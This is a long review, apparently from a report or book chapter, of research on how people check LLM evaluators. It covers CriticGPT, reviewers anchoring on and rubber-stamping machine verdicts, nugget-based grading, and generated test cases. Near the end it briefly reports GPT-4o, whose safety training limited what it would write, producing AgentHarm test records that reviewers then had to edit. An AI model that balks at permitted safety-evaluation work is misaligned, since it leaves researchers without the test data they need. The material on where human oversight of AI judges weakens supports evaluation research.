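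To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught more of the bugs inserted into code than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist and more trivial faults than people did. In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit them. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone and had fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but they were no more complete than CriticGPT's.

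This may be partly because contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but seldom added their own. A list of suspected faults may lead reviewers to check those faults and stop looking for others.

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to check human ratings. They ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, then had people re-rate the answers in which it found a problem, with its critiques to help them. In 24% of cases, the new rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated answers that had been called flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This suggests that critiques can uncover mistakes people miss, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because CriticGPT had already selected the more suspicious answers for the first group and some raters may have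 accepted complaints that were wrong.

OpenAI now uses this approach in its own work. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that the company's automated code reviewer checks every proposed change to its internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer worked much better when it had access to the whole codebase, not just the changed lines. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, named over-reliance by developers as a new risk. Positive reactions are weak evidence about this risk, because developers can react only to the comments they see.

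Newer critics still miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced code and analyses with planted errors, and models including Gemini models and GPT-5.4 reviewed the work. An automated check found that combined reviews from different models caught only 56.7% of the planted errors. A person who looked only at the faults listed in those reviews would have missed the other 43%.

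## Judging before or after seeing the machine's verdict

A tool can hold back the evaluator's verdict until the reviewer has reached a judgment, and then show it. In the common workflow, the reviewer sees the evaluator's score first and then confirms or corrects it.

Seeing the machine's verdict first can anchor reviewers, since people tend to adjust too little from an initial answer. A reviewer who sees a news sentence already labeled "Non-biased" looks for a reason to change the label, while a reviewer who sees no label has to judge the sentence from scratch. Confirming a label is also less work, often a single click. At the extreme, reviewers rubber-stamp verdicts, approving them without checking.

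Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials may be approving its ratings without enough scrutiny, though the figures don't prove it, since "high risk" needn't mean "more likely than not to reoffend". That possibility is a reason to test whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing the system's rating.

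### Judging defendants with a fictitious AI

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants judged defendants in criminal cases with help from an invented AI system. The system gave a high or low probability of guilt but no reasons. Neither experiment involved an LLM evaluator.

In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain each read three cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The testimonies in each case all pointed toward guilt or all toward innocence. One group of 76 saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other 74 gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

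| On the case the AI got wrong | AI's assessment first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when giving their own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong assessment | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's mistake were much more accurate than people who had already seen it (p < 0.001). Most of this advantage disappeared once they saw the mistake, and the remaining 9-point difference was not statistically significant. A tool that lets reviewers revise their answers should therefore keep the original ones.

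Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment. Another 67 answered "medium", which Agudo and colleagues counted as wrong. Some of these 67 may have been hedging sensibly, since a second opinion had just contradicted the testimony. A reviewer choosing between "Biased" and "Non-biased" can't hedge, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have answered without a middle option.

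In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers considered nine cases with clearer testimony and gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong about three cases. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who had already seen the AI's mistake gave an average guilt rating of 28.2, compared with 18.1 for those who hadn't. When it pointed to guilt, the ratings were 70.8 and 79.8. Seeing the mistake first shifted the average rating by about 10 points, which was not enough to reverse the average verdict. With the AI's assessment on screen, about 30% of each group correctly judged all three of the cases the AI got wrong.

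Seeing a correct assessment first may help. In the first experiment, 63.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. There was no significant difference in the second experiment.

Agudo and colleagues review earlier experiments whose results were more favorable to judging first. In one, people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and they were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In another, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those who answered before seeing a suggestion followed fewer wrong ones. So it is fairly clear that people judge better before they see a wrong answer, but less clear how much of that advantage remains in their final decision.

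### Labels that move toward the model

Labeling text is closer to what a reviewer of an LLM evaluator does. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from recorded conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts from New York discussions about COVID-19, with 20 possible themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's, either as a line of text or as highlighted options.

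The majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked when people worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the extra time may have gone to a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple test questions about as often as those who didn't.

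Some of this shift may be an improvement. With 20 themes to remember, people working alone probably overlook a few, and a suggestion could remind them of one they would have chosen if they had remembered it. The themes have no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't separate useful reminders from undue influence.

The shift is a problem for an audit either way. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same. Developers risk the same inflation if they estimate an evaluator's accuracy from the share of its verdicts that reviewers leave unchanged. The LongDS-Bench auditors avoided this by grading without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.

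Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026, *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*) found a similar convergence among people labeling social-media comments about housing. The labelers first worked alone on one set of comments, then corrected a language model's labels on another. In the second round they agreed with each other much more and used the labels in different proportions. The model's labels showed no similar shift between the two sets, so differences between the comments probably don't explain the change.

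### When the model's label is better

The closest test with an LLM judge comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology read sentences from AI-written answers and decided whether a cited passage supported each one fully, partly or not at all. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors' labels with GPT-4o's.

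On 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch and matched GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label while they worked and matched it on 72% of 4,165 pairs. Because the topics differed, some of this increase may not be due to anchoring. The assessors also didn't accept the labels automatically, since they rejected 28% of them.

Many of those rejections may have been mistakes. Another person relabeled a random sample of 537 disagreements from scratch. Where assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, this person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37%. If the new labels were right, the assessors' changes lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points (28% of labels times the 15-point difference). Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a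 passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic.

One person's opinion on a vague three-level scale is weak evidence, but the result fits the formula for accuracy after review. If an evaluator is more accurate than its reviewers, the final labels can improve when reviewers lean toward its verdicts, but those labels are then no longer an independent measure of the evaluator.

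### Translators who kept looking for errors

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) found less over-reliance. In the study, 21 professional translators checked English-to-German translations in which a GPT-4-based system had already marked likely errors. They could delete, change or add marks, and then scored each translation without seeing a score from the AI. To test whether the translators were still reading carefully, the researchers planted errors that the AI's marks left out.

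The translators marked 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% in a group that worked without AI marks. They made as many edits at the end of the job as at the beginning. They also seemed to notice when the AI was unreliable, since they accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after it.

The researchers concluded that over-reliance was low, but the AI still influenced the results. Translators who started from its marks ended up marking 1.63 errors per segment, close to the AI's own 1.51, while those without help marked 0.45. Average scores fell from 81.8 to 76.7 out of 100. Many of the extra errors may be real ones that the unaided group missed, but the planted errors can't show whether they are. The planted errors were also easy to recognize (one turned the end of a sentence about a postponed meeting into nonsense about squirrels),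 so the test provides little evidence about subtle mistakes.

The scores also reflected the planted errors less reliably when translators saw AI marks. Translators without the marks scored the damaged version below the original 86% of the time, compared with 76% for those with them. Zouhar and colleagues advise against using the method to test automatic metrics, as an audit of an evaluator would, because the results favor the metric that supplied the marks.

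*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports a benefit from reviewing earlier marks. Raters edited marks made by themselves, another person or an automatic system, and the quality of the annotations improved, mostly because the raters found errors the first pass had missed. Perhaps a list of marked errors anchors people less than an overall verdict does, because each mark is a small claim they can check. But these raters were professional translators, unlike the workers in the COVID-19 study, so the form of the help may not be the main reason the results differ.

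### Which mistakes reviewers leave alone

In the largest of these experiments, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures but labeled them on screen as an AI's. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required applying the task's written rules, they caught only 31%. If this carries over to LLM evaluators, reviewers who see the verdict will miss misapplied criteria far more often than simple misreadings.

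Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, than the other half, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% without the requirement). As Beck and colleagues note, the requirement increased over-reliance, but it also reduced false corrections. With a very accurate evaluator, the reduction in false corrections might outweigh the additional missed errors.

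Three wrong figures at the start had no lasting effect on how carefully people checked, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. People with favorable attitudes toward AI missed more errors. No group read the tables without a suggested figure, so the experiment shows what affects checking but doesn't measure anchoring.

Developers also can't assume that reviewers will catch the worst mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people monitored an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors and 64% of the rest. The cases that mislead an algorithm most may also mislead people.

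### Dietz's argument against both workflows

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that the two usual ways of involving people both fail. When people verify and correct an evaluator's verdicts, they anchor on those verdicts and rubber-stamp them. When they grade a test set without help, the task is hard and tiring, since they may have to give a single score to a long answer on a complicated subject. They overlook details, interpret the rubric differently from one another and change their criteria as they go. The single score also doesn't show what the grader liked or disliked.

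The first half of this argument goes further than the evidence. Dietz's essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites the experiments with defendants as showing that people usually agree blindly with a wrong judge, but five out of six people in the first experiment did not. In the label studies, people were pulled toward the model's answer, sometimes strongly, though the TREC assessors still changed more than a quarter of the labels.

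The second half has better support. Some of the translators repeated their work two months later. Without AI marks, their new scores correlated only weakly with their earlier ones (0.22). With AI marks, the correlation was 0.49, though seeing the same marks twice would make anyone more consistent.

### Grading with nuggets

Dietz proposes that people decide what a good answer must contain and that a language model look for it. Each required piece of information is called a nugget. TREC has used nuggets for about two decades, but its assessors originally had to match them to answers by hand, which was expensive. The prototype divides the work as follows:

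1. The expert reads answers from several AI systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or writes notes. In an example about avocados, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and notes that the fruit's popularity has increased crime.
2. The expert marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
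3. A language model combines the highlight and the note into one standard question, here about how rising demand for avocados has contributed to crime and law-enforcement problems in Mexico. The expert can edit it.
4. Before saving the nugget, the expert previews which answers the model would match to it, with quotations and a grade from 1 to 5. If the wording is too narrow, it will match nothing. If it is too broad, it will match every answer and won't separate good ones from bad.
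5. The model checks every answer for every nugget and records its evidence. The tool turns the results into scores, which can give more weight to essential facts and penalize unwanted ones.
6. The expert inspects the resulting ranking, tries different weights, and checks that low-ranked systems really did leave out useful information.

The model may not add its own nuggets, so every criterion can be traced to something a person did. The expert decides what matters before seeing any grades, which should reduce anchoring on a verdict. A list of required facts also helps judges notice omissions, as in Zhang's experiment.

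But the paper describes a prototype and reports no user study. Nobody has measured whether experts find more of an evaluator's errors this way, or how long they take.

Some of the old problems could return in other forms. The expert sees AI answers before writing any nuggets, so a fact that all the answers omit may never be listed. In the final step, someone who expects a particular system to win could adjust the weights until it does. The standard wording may also lose part of the expert's meaning. A question about how demand has contributed to crime doesn't state the expected answer, so the model might match it to a response that discusses the subject but gets the facts wrong.

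The matching also needs checking. It resembles the TREC task, where GPT-4o sometimes reported partial support when a passage merely had a similar theme. Current models probably do this better, but a person who checks their matches is again confirming or correcting a machine's verdict, though each decision is smaller and comes with a quotation. Nuggets also suit answers full of facts better than stories or advertisements, and the expert needs a new list for each question.

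### What it costs to judge first

Judging before seeing the machine's verdict may add less time than it seems to. The translators took 58 seconds per segment without AI marks and 52 with them, about 10% less, and the workers who labeled conversations saved no time. Reading carefully enough to catch errors already takes most of the effort of judging. These texts were short, though, averaging 18 words in the translation study. With a long report or a large piece of code, a verdict that points to one passage could save much more time.

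Fatigue is harder to avoid, and it might lead to labeling errors like the TREC assessors' oversights. Shorter sessions would probably help more than showing tired people a machine's verdict they can accept.

Unsettled criteria are a problem whether reviewers grade before or after seeing the machine's verdict, even in a tool like EvalGen that lets people grade first. A reviewer can treat the first 20 or so outputs as practice and grade them again at the end. If many grades change, the criterion needs rewriting before anyone uses the grades to measure the evaluator.

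A developer also doesn't need independent judgments for every verdict. One person spending about a minute on each output could grade a random sample of 200 short outputs in a little over three hours. If the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, the sample would contain about 20 of its errors, and the developer could estimate the error rate to within about 4 percentage points, provided the person's grades are right.

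They won't all be right, so the disagreements need another look. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and someone else settle the differences. It would help if the reviewer settling them didn't know which label came from the AI. In the LongDS-Bench audit, that would have meant rereading 31 of 450 answers. On the TREC topics that assessors labeled from scratch, it would have meant rereading 44% of the pairs. There, writing clearer definitions of full and partial support would probably be a better use of the time.

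## Generating and editing test cases

A random sample of outputs gives a fair estimate of how often an evaluator is wrong, but it may contain few of the cases that a criterion handles badly. A reviewer can look for those cases by writing an output, deciding what verdict it deserves and running the evaluator on it. Language models can write such test cases in seconds, and Do and colleagues studied whether generated cases help people improve their criteria. Participants liked the cases and were happy with their final criteria, but the evaluator agreed with them on less than 60% of examples they hadn't used while refining the criteria.

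### How one text exposes a faulty definition

The news engineer first defined "Biased" as considering only one perspective. That definition gives the right verdict on a plainly one-sided sentence and on a balanced one, so testing it on those would not have revealed a problem. The generated text exposed the flaw because it mentioned two viewpoints but favored one, which the engineer meant to count as biased but the definition did not cover.

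The engineer then rewrote both definitions and had the tool expand the first phrase of the text before running the evaluator again. The new verdict was the expected one, but since the criterion and the text had both changed, it didn't show which change was responsible. Rerunning the evaluator on the original text with the new definitions would have been a better test.

Next, the engineer tried "Women often struggle with technical jobs" and a version about non-technical careers. The evaluator correctly labeled both as biased. But every case tried after the rewrite was biased, so a definition that flagged everything would also have passed. The new wording, "favoring one side, group, or outcome", might wrongly flag a neutral report that a court ruled for one side. To find out, the engineer would need to test some fair sentences that look slightly unfair.

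*Rubricon* (2026) automates this kind of search. A model writes a weak answer that satisfies the current rubric, a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists the answer's flaws, and a model turns the valid complaints into new criteria. The instructions include a warning that some complaints may apply only to that answer. People face the same risk when they write a criterion around one example, like the one about Vivien Leigh's dress.

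### AdaTest++ and earlier audits of models

Before LLM evaluators became common, people used language models to generate test cases for auditing other kinds of model. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaTest++, which lets users write tests by hand, ask for more tests like the ones they have saved, or describe the tests they want. One user, for example, asked for sentences that explain a situation and refer to a person's criminal history.

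Six practitioners each spent 30 minutes with the tool. Three looked for identity-based bias in a Microsoft sentiment classifier, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They saved 1.67 tests per minute, about half of them failures. The tool's language model wrote 80% of the failures in the sentiment task and 64% in the question-answering task. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many failures the participants would have found without the tool.

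Participants sometimes looked only for evidence that supported their suspicions. Two who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the questions it answered correctly. Another, looking for bias against Mormons, asked for biased sentences but not for neutral ones for comparison. Similarly, the news engineer tested the new definition only on sentences it should flag.

AdaTest++ also offered a "Not sure" label and collected tests given that label in a separate folder. Participants used the label when the task was unclear, for example when the classifier rated a sentence about a single mother working to support her children as positive. Someone auditing an evaluator could use such a folder to find where the criterion needs work.

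### Settings, borderline cases and edits in EvalAssist

To generate test cases in EvalAssist, the user chooses a domain such as news or healthcare, a persona such as an opinion columnist or a propagandist, and a length, from one or two sentences up to nine. The user also sets how many cases to generate for each option of the criterion and how many borderline cases, which fit no option clearly.

The tool puts these choices into a generation prompt, which instructs a model to write the test case. The prompt includes the criterion and the description of the option that the text should match, and tells the model to follow the description strictly. Ordinary generated cases can therefore fail to reveal flaws in the description itself. If the description of "Biased" is faulty, the model will write a text that fits it, and an evaluator that reads the same description will probably agree that the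 text fits.

Generating borderline cases is one way to avoid this problem. A model reads the criterion, describes an extra option between the existing ones, and then writes a text that fits it. In an example from *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab et al., 2025), DeepSeek V3 named the middle option for a toxicity criterion "Potentially Toxic" and described it as including sarcasm or humor that readers could misinterpret. The tool hides this description from the user, although it determines what counts as borderline. Reviewers would benefit from reading it, because the cases the model treats as borderline may not be the ones they find hard.

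A user could also ask for particular kinds of hard cases. *Autorubric* (2026) includes 10 to 20 deliberately ambiguous samples, such as answers that are well written but wrong, advice that is correct for a different country, and polite refusals that don't answer the question. Each kind tests for a specific mistake. For example, a well-written wrong answer shows whether good style raises a judge's verdict on accuracy.

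Users can edit any case by highlighting some words and choosing to paraphrase, elaborate, shorten or regenerate them. Regenerating replaces them with words that have a different meaning, such as "social work" instead of "tech jobs". This lets users change one detail and see whether the verdict changes.

The reviewer still has to read the edits. The instruction for paraphrasing is to preserve the original meaning, but its examples include changing "terrorist" to "extremist" and "men" to "human". Either change could affect whether a sentence is biased. If the verdict then changed, the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the evaluator was inconsistent.

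### A study with 24 practitioners

Do and colleagues recruited 24 people who evaluate text at a large technology company. Each person developed two sets of criteria, one for whether news sentences were biased (two options) and one for whether requests were polite, neutral or impolite (three options). For one task they had to generate at least one test case with the tool, and for the other they had to supply at least one manually. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with tools. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the tool's test cases and graded all the cases.

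Some people in pilot sessions found it too hard to invent test cases on the spot, so the researchers gave everyone in the manual condition a link to ten real examples. Thirteen people used them, and the other 11 wrote their own test cases. Providing the examples made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that the manual condition mixed two methods.

| | Generated cases | Manual cases |
|---|---|---|
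| Test cases per person | 9.08 | 5.21 |
| Words per test case | 32.2 | 16.2 |
| People who tied a criterion to one example or domain | 1 | 6 |
| People who added rigid rules, such as a length limit | 2 | 6 |
| People who used explanations to refine criteria | 2 | 0 |
| Median satisfaction with the final criteria (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Agreement on the person's own test cases | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on 20 held-out examples | 0.57 | 0.59 |

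Twenty of the 24 participants (83%) preferred generating test cases with the tool, mostly because it was fast and gave them more variety. Two preferred the manual method, and one of them said they could think of examples that the tool might not have generated. The other two had no preference.

Participants used significantly more test cases when they could generate them (p < 0.001), in about the same time. The cases were twice as long, so people had roughly three and a half times as much text to read. Workload did not differ significantly. Five people said they preferred the tool because it reduced their workload, but ratings of mental demand were slightly higher with it (p = 0.08). Perhaps the tool made each case easier to produce, and people used the time they saved to review more of them.

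Generating more cases didn't always add variety. On average, people tried only 1.5 domains and 1.75 personas, but they generated cases for nearly every option, including the borderline one. Do and colleagues suggest that the interface encouraged this, because it listed all the options with a default of one case each, while the menus for domains and personas allowed only one choice at a time. A tool could get broader coverage by selecting several personas by default.

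Six people tied a criterion to a specific example or domain in the manual condition, but only one did so with generated cases. One of the six copied a test sentence into the definition of "Non-biased". Seeing a wider range of texts may have discouraged people from relying on one of them, a problem the earlier EvalAssist study had identified. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers didn't test the difference, and even if the person who did this with generated cases was also among the six, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

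### Agreement on old and new examples

The evaluator's agreement with participants on their own test cases was 0.85 with generated cases and 0.89 with manual ones. Before the session, each participant had labeled 20 other examples for each task. When the researchers ran the final criteria on those examples, agreement was only 0.57 and 0.59. Neither difference between the two conditions was significant.

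Half of the participants in each condition had the two-option task and half had the three-option task, so random guessing would have agreed with them about 42% of the time. The final criteria did better, but participants still disagreed with the verdicts on eight or nine examples out of 20. The paper doesn't report results for the two tasks separately, so agreement may have been much higher on one than the other.

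The gap probably arose mainly because people adjusted their criteria until the evaluator gave the verdicts they expected on a handful of cases. With only five cases, fixing one disagreement raises agreement by 20 percentage points, whether or not the new wording helps on other cases. People may also have changed the expected verdict after reading the evaluator's explanation, as some participants in the earlier study did.

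The gap was just as large in the manual condition, so generated text can't explain most of it. Do and colleagues also found no significant difference between people who wrote their own cases and people who used the real examples. Criteria drift could explain some of the gap, since participants labeled the held-out examples before they had worked on their criteria and might have labeled a few differently afterward. Asking them to label the examples again at the end would have shown how much their standards had changed.

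The study also doesn't show whether refining the criteria helped, because the researchers measured held-out agreement only for the final criteria and not for the first drafts. Five people with generated cases and four with manual ones never changed their criteria. Do and colleagues conclude that generated data was as effective as hand-crafted data, but it is possible that neither improved the criteria.

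Participants in both conditions were very satisfied with their criteria. Their satisfaction was reasonable, since they had seen the evaluator agree with them on most of their cases, but it was a poor guide to how well the criteria would work on new text. Do and colleagues suggest that people may also value criteria more if they created them. A developer shouldn't stop refining a criterion just because it seems to work.

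A better check is to label some examples in advance and look at the evaluator's verdicts on them only after the criterion is finished. Twenty examples per person were enough for a study that averaged over 24 people, but one developer would need more. At 58% agreement, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 examples and 10 points with 100. Anyone who revises the criterion after seeing the results needs a new set of labeled examples for the next check.

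People may also need more help in learning from their test cases. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that has users explain why an output is wrong, then generates similar cases to test whether the reason applies more widely. In a study, 16 people wrote more detailed instructions and got model behavior closer to what they intended with this tool than with a simpler one. They were refining instructions for an LLM application, not criteria for an evaluator, but testing a reason on similar cases would suit an evaluator just as well.

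### What the study leaves open about prompts and explanations

EvalAssist has a button that shows the evaluator's rationale and, for a generated case, the generation prompt. Only two participants used explanations to improve their criteria when they had generated cases, and none did in the manual condition. Others may have read the explanations without mentioning them or changing anything.

The study compared two ways of getting test cases and had no condition that hid the prompts or rationales, so it cannot show the effect of revealing either. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give all participants the same generator, hide the rationale or the generation prompt from some, and compare held-out agreement. They would also need to check for harm, since a persuasive rationale can lead people to accept a wrong verdict.

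### When the same model writes and grades the cases

Santillán Cooper and colleagues interviewed five practitioners while designing the generator. Four of them avoided synthetic data for final evaluation or considered it a last resort. One called it a "copy of a copy", in which each step could amplify a bias. Another worried that reusing a model's output for both training and evaluation would inflate its scores.

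Using the same model to generate and grade test cases can create a problem called circularity. If a model mainly associates bias with loaded language, it will write biased examples full of loaded language and then recognize them easily. It may neither write nor recognize an article that misleads readers by leaving out one side's best argument, so it would pass every test despite missing this kind of bias. Santillán Cooper and colleagues recommend using different models to generate and grade, but Do and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B for both because it was fast and did reasonably well at each.

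Generating test cases with a different model from the judge may not be enough if the two models are related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favor models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model descended from it, or from another model in the same family. This finding is about training data, not test cases, but it's a reason to choose a generator from a different company than the judge.

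*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) argues for synthetic data. Its method has a model damage good texts by controlled amounts, then checks whether automatic metrics detect the damage. For question answering, the results had a correlation above 0.9 with those from human ratings, though the correlation was weaker for summaries and translations. But the paper calls circularity a critical issue when the same model generates and judges the texts, as in Do and colleagues' study.

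The audit with AdaTest++ shows that a test can be useful even when the same model generates the questions and answers them. GPT-3 powered both the question-answering bot and the test generator, yet each participant found about 20 wrong answers. A model can write a question that it can't answer, and people decided which answers were wrong. EvalAssist has the same human check if users set the expected verdicts themselves. The remaining danger is missing a kind of case that the model doesn't generate and the user doesn't think of.

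Removing people from the process is riskier. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method in which a model rewrote parts of a rubric that five LLM judges interpreted differently. Afterward, the judges agreed more with each other, but not more with people.

### Generated text is too tidy

Language models tend to write more grammatical, better-organized sentences than real users do. Do and colleagues found that their generated test cases lacked the slang, jargon and errors of real text, and that cases generated with the same settings were sometimes nearly identical. An evaluator could do well on such cases and still fail on real ones.

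In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a large gap of this kind in mathematics. They collected 224 high-school students' exam answers and had language models write 224 more for the same problems, imitating students of varying ability. Experts marked both sets. As a judge, Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the expert's mark to 67.6% of the model-written answers but only 37.7% of the students'. The other three judges, including GPT-5.2, also did worse on the students' answers, by 12 to 20 percentage points. A second person who re-marked 50 of the students' answers matched the first expert 82% of the time, so the marking rules weren't the main problem.

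Some of the gap may come from data preparation, since software had to transcribe the students' handwritten answers. But the students' mistakes were also more varied than the models', which fell into a few predictable patterns. Changing the surface style did not close the gap, so asking a generator to add typos and slang probably wouldn't make its cases realistic enough. A developer with even a few real outputs should use them to check the evaluator and use generated cases for situations that the real ones don't cover.

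Privacy rules can make it difficult to test an evaluator on real customer conversations. In one of Santillán Cooper and colleagues' examples, an engineer who can't use them generates conversations to test a toxicity evaluator and finds that it wrongly flags replies that repeat a customer's angry words to show empathy. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show how often the evaluator will be wrong about real customers.

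### Cases with the wrong expected verdict

A generated case may also not match the generation prompt. If someone asks a model for a false answer and it gives a true one, an evaluator that accepts the answer is right but appears to be wrong. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how far this can mislead a researcher.

Ballı tested whether LLM judges could tell true answers from false ones in Turkish and English. DeepSeek wrote both the true and the false answers for the Turkish items. One judge, GLM, scored about 64% on these and 96% on the English items, and the Turkish result held when Ballı increased the sample from 50 to 500 items. When Gemini wrote the answers instead, GLM scored 100%, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular. Ballı developed an explanation based on how much Turkish was in each model's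 training data.

Ballı then read the answers. The program had limited DeepSeek to five tokens (roughly, pieces of words), a limit meant for judges that only had to reply "A" or "B". None of the supposedly false answers was a proper false answer, as 81% were the beginnings of stock phrases such as "Of course", 12% were copies of the true answer, and the rest were other fragments. After Ballı raised the limit, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's items too.

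Ballı argues that statistics on the judges' behavior can't reveal a fault in the test cases, and that only reading the cases did. This is slightly overstated, because an earlier check had turned up a clue in the length of the answers, which averaged two words for DeepSeek and about 45 for Gemini. Ballı took this difference as a reason the test cases were hard to judge, and recognized that they were broken only after reading them.

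The "test oracle" in the title is a software testing term for a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. If a script makes a false answer by changing a number in a true one, comparing the two texts shows whether the change worked. Ballı tried this on 50 sentences, 20 of which the script had deliberately left unchanged, and the comparison identified all 20. But this method produces only the errors that someone has programmed, and they can look unnatural. Answers that a model writes freely can't be checked with such a simple comparison, so somebody has to read them.

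Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 cases from each generator, language and prompt before calculating anything. If a share p of the cases is faulty, the number needed to see at least one with probability C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To be 99% certain of finding at least one faulty case, a reader needs to read 13 cases if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading 15 cases is therefore enough to discover a broken generator, but the reader may miss an occasional wrong label. The formula also assumes that the reader recognizes a faulty case. It is easy to see that a two-word fragment is faulty, but much harder to judge whether a sentence is slightly biased, as it is supposed to be.

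This was one programming mistake in one project, and an EvalAssist user who reads every case would have noticed it immediately. Developers who check a few cases, approve the settings and then generate hundreds are more likely to miss such a mistake. Even published examples can be confusing. Santillán Cooper and colleagues print a generation prompt that asks for a toxic customer-service reply, followed by a reply that only calls the billing system "a little finicky". They meant to illustrate a borderline case and may have printed the wrong prompt with it. Anyone who relied on that prompt for the expected verdict would have labeled a harmless reply toxic.

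### Accepting, editing or rejecting generated cases

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the research organization RAND that makes human review part of generating tests. The tool alters existing outputs. Some changes should reverse the evaluator's verdict, such as rewriting a response so that it breaks the rubric. Others should not affect the verdict, such as adding blank lines or rephrasing a sentence. A reviewer can then accept, edit or reject each altered output and its expected score.

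The tool can also edit records of AI agents performing multi-step tasks. One model plans the changes, another makes them, and a third can check the result. The reviewer sees the original record and the changes marked in red and green, which makes small edits easier to find in a long text.

Dev and colleagues tried the tool on small samples from four benchmarks. On three of them, which covered harmful requests, national-security risks and student essays, the reviewer accepted the generated cases without edits. The fourth, AgentHarm, contains records of agents asked to do harmful things. The reviewer had to edit 14 of the 16 AgentHarm records that the tool had altered to break the rubric, but only 2 of the 16 altered to satisfy it. The researchers attribute this mainly to GPT-4o, which made the changes and whose safety training limited what it would write. Review therefore mattered most for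 the cases meant to contain bad behavior, which a safety evaluator needs most.

After these edits, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Three records are too few to show that one judge is better than another.

A reviewer's acceptance of a case doesn't prove that its expected verdict is right. On the national-security benchmark, the four judges gave the expected verdict on only half of the responses that the tool had rewritten to reverse the verdict. The judges may have missed real violations, or some rewrites may not have broken the rubric. Another model had checked the rewrites, and the reviewer could see the intended score, which could have influenced the reviewer's decision. A second person could label a few of the cases without seeing that score, which would help determine whether the judges or the expected verdicts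 were wrong.

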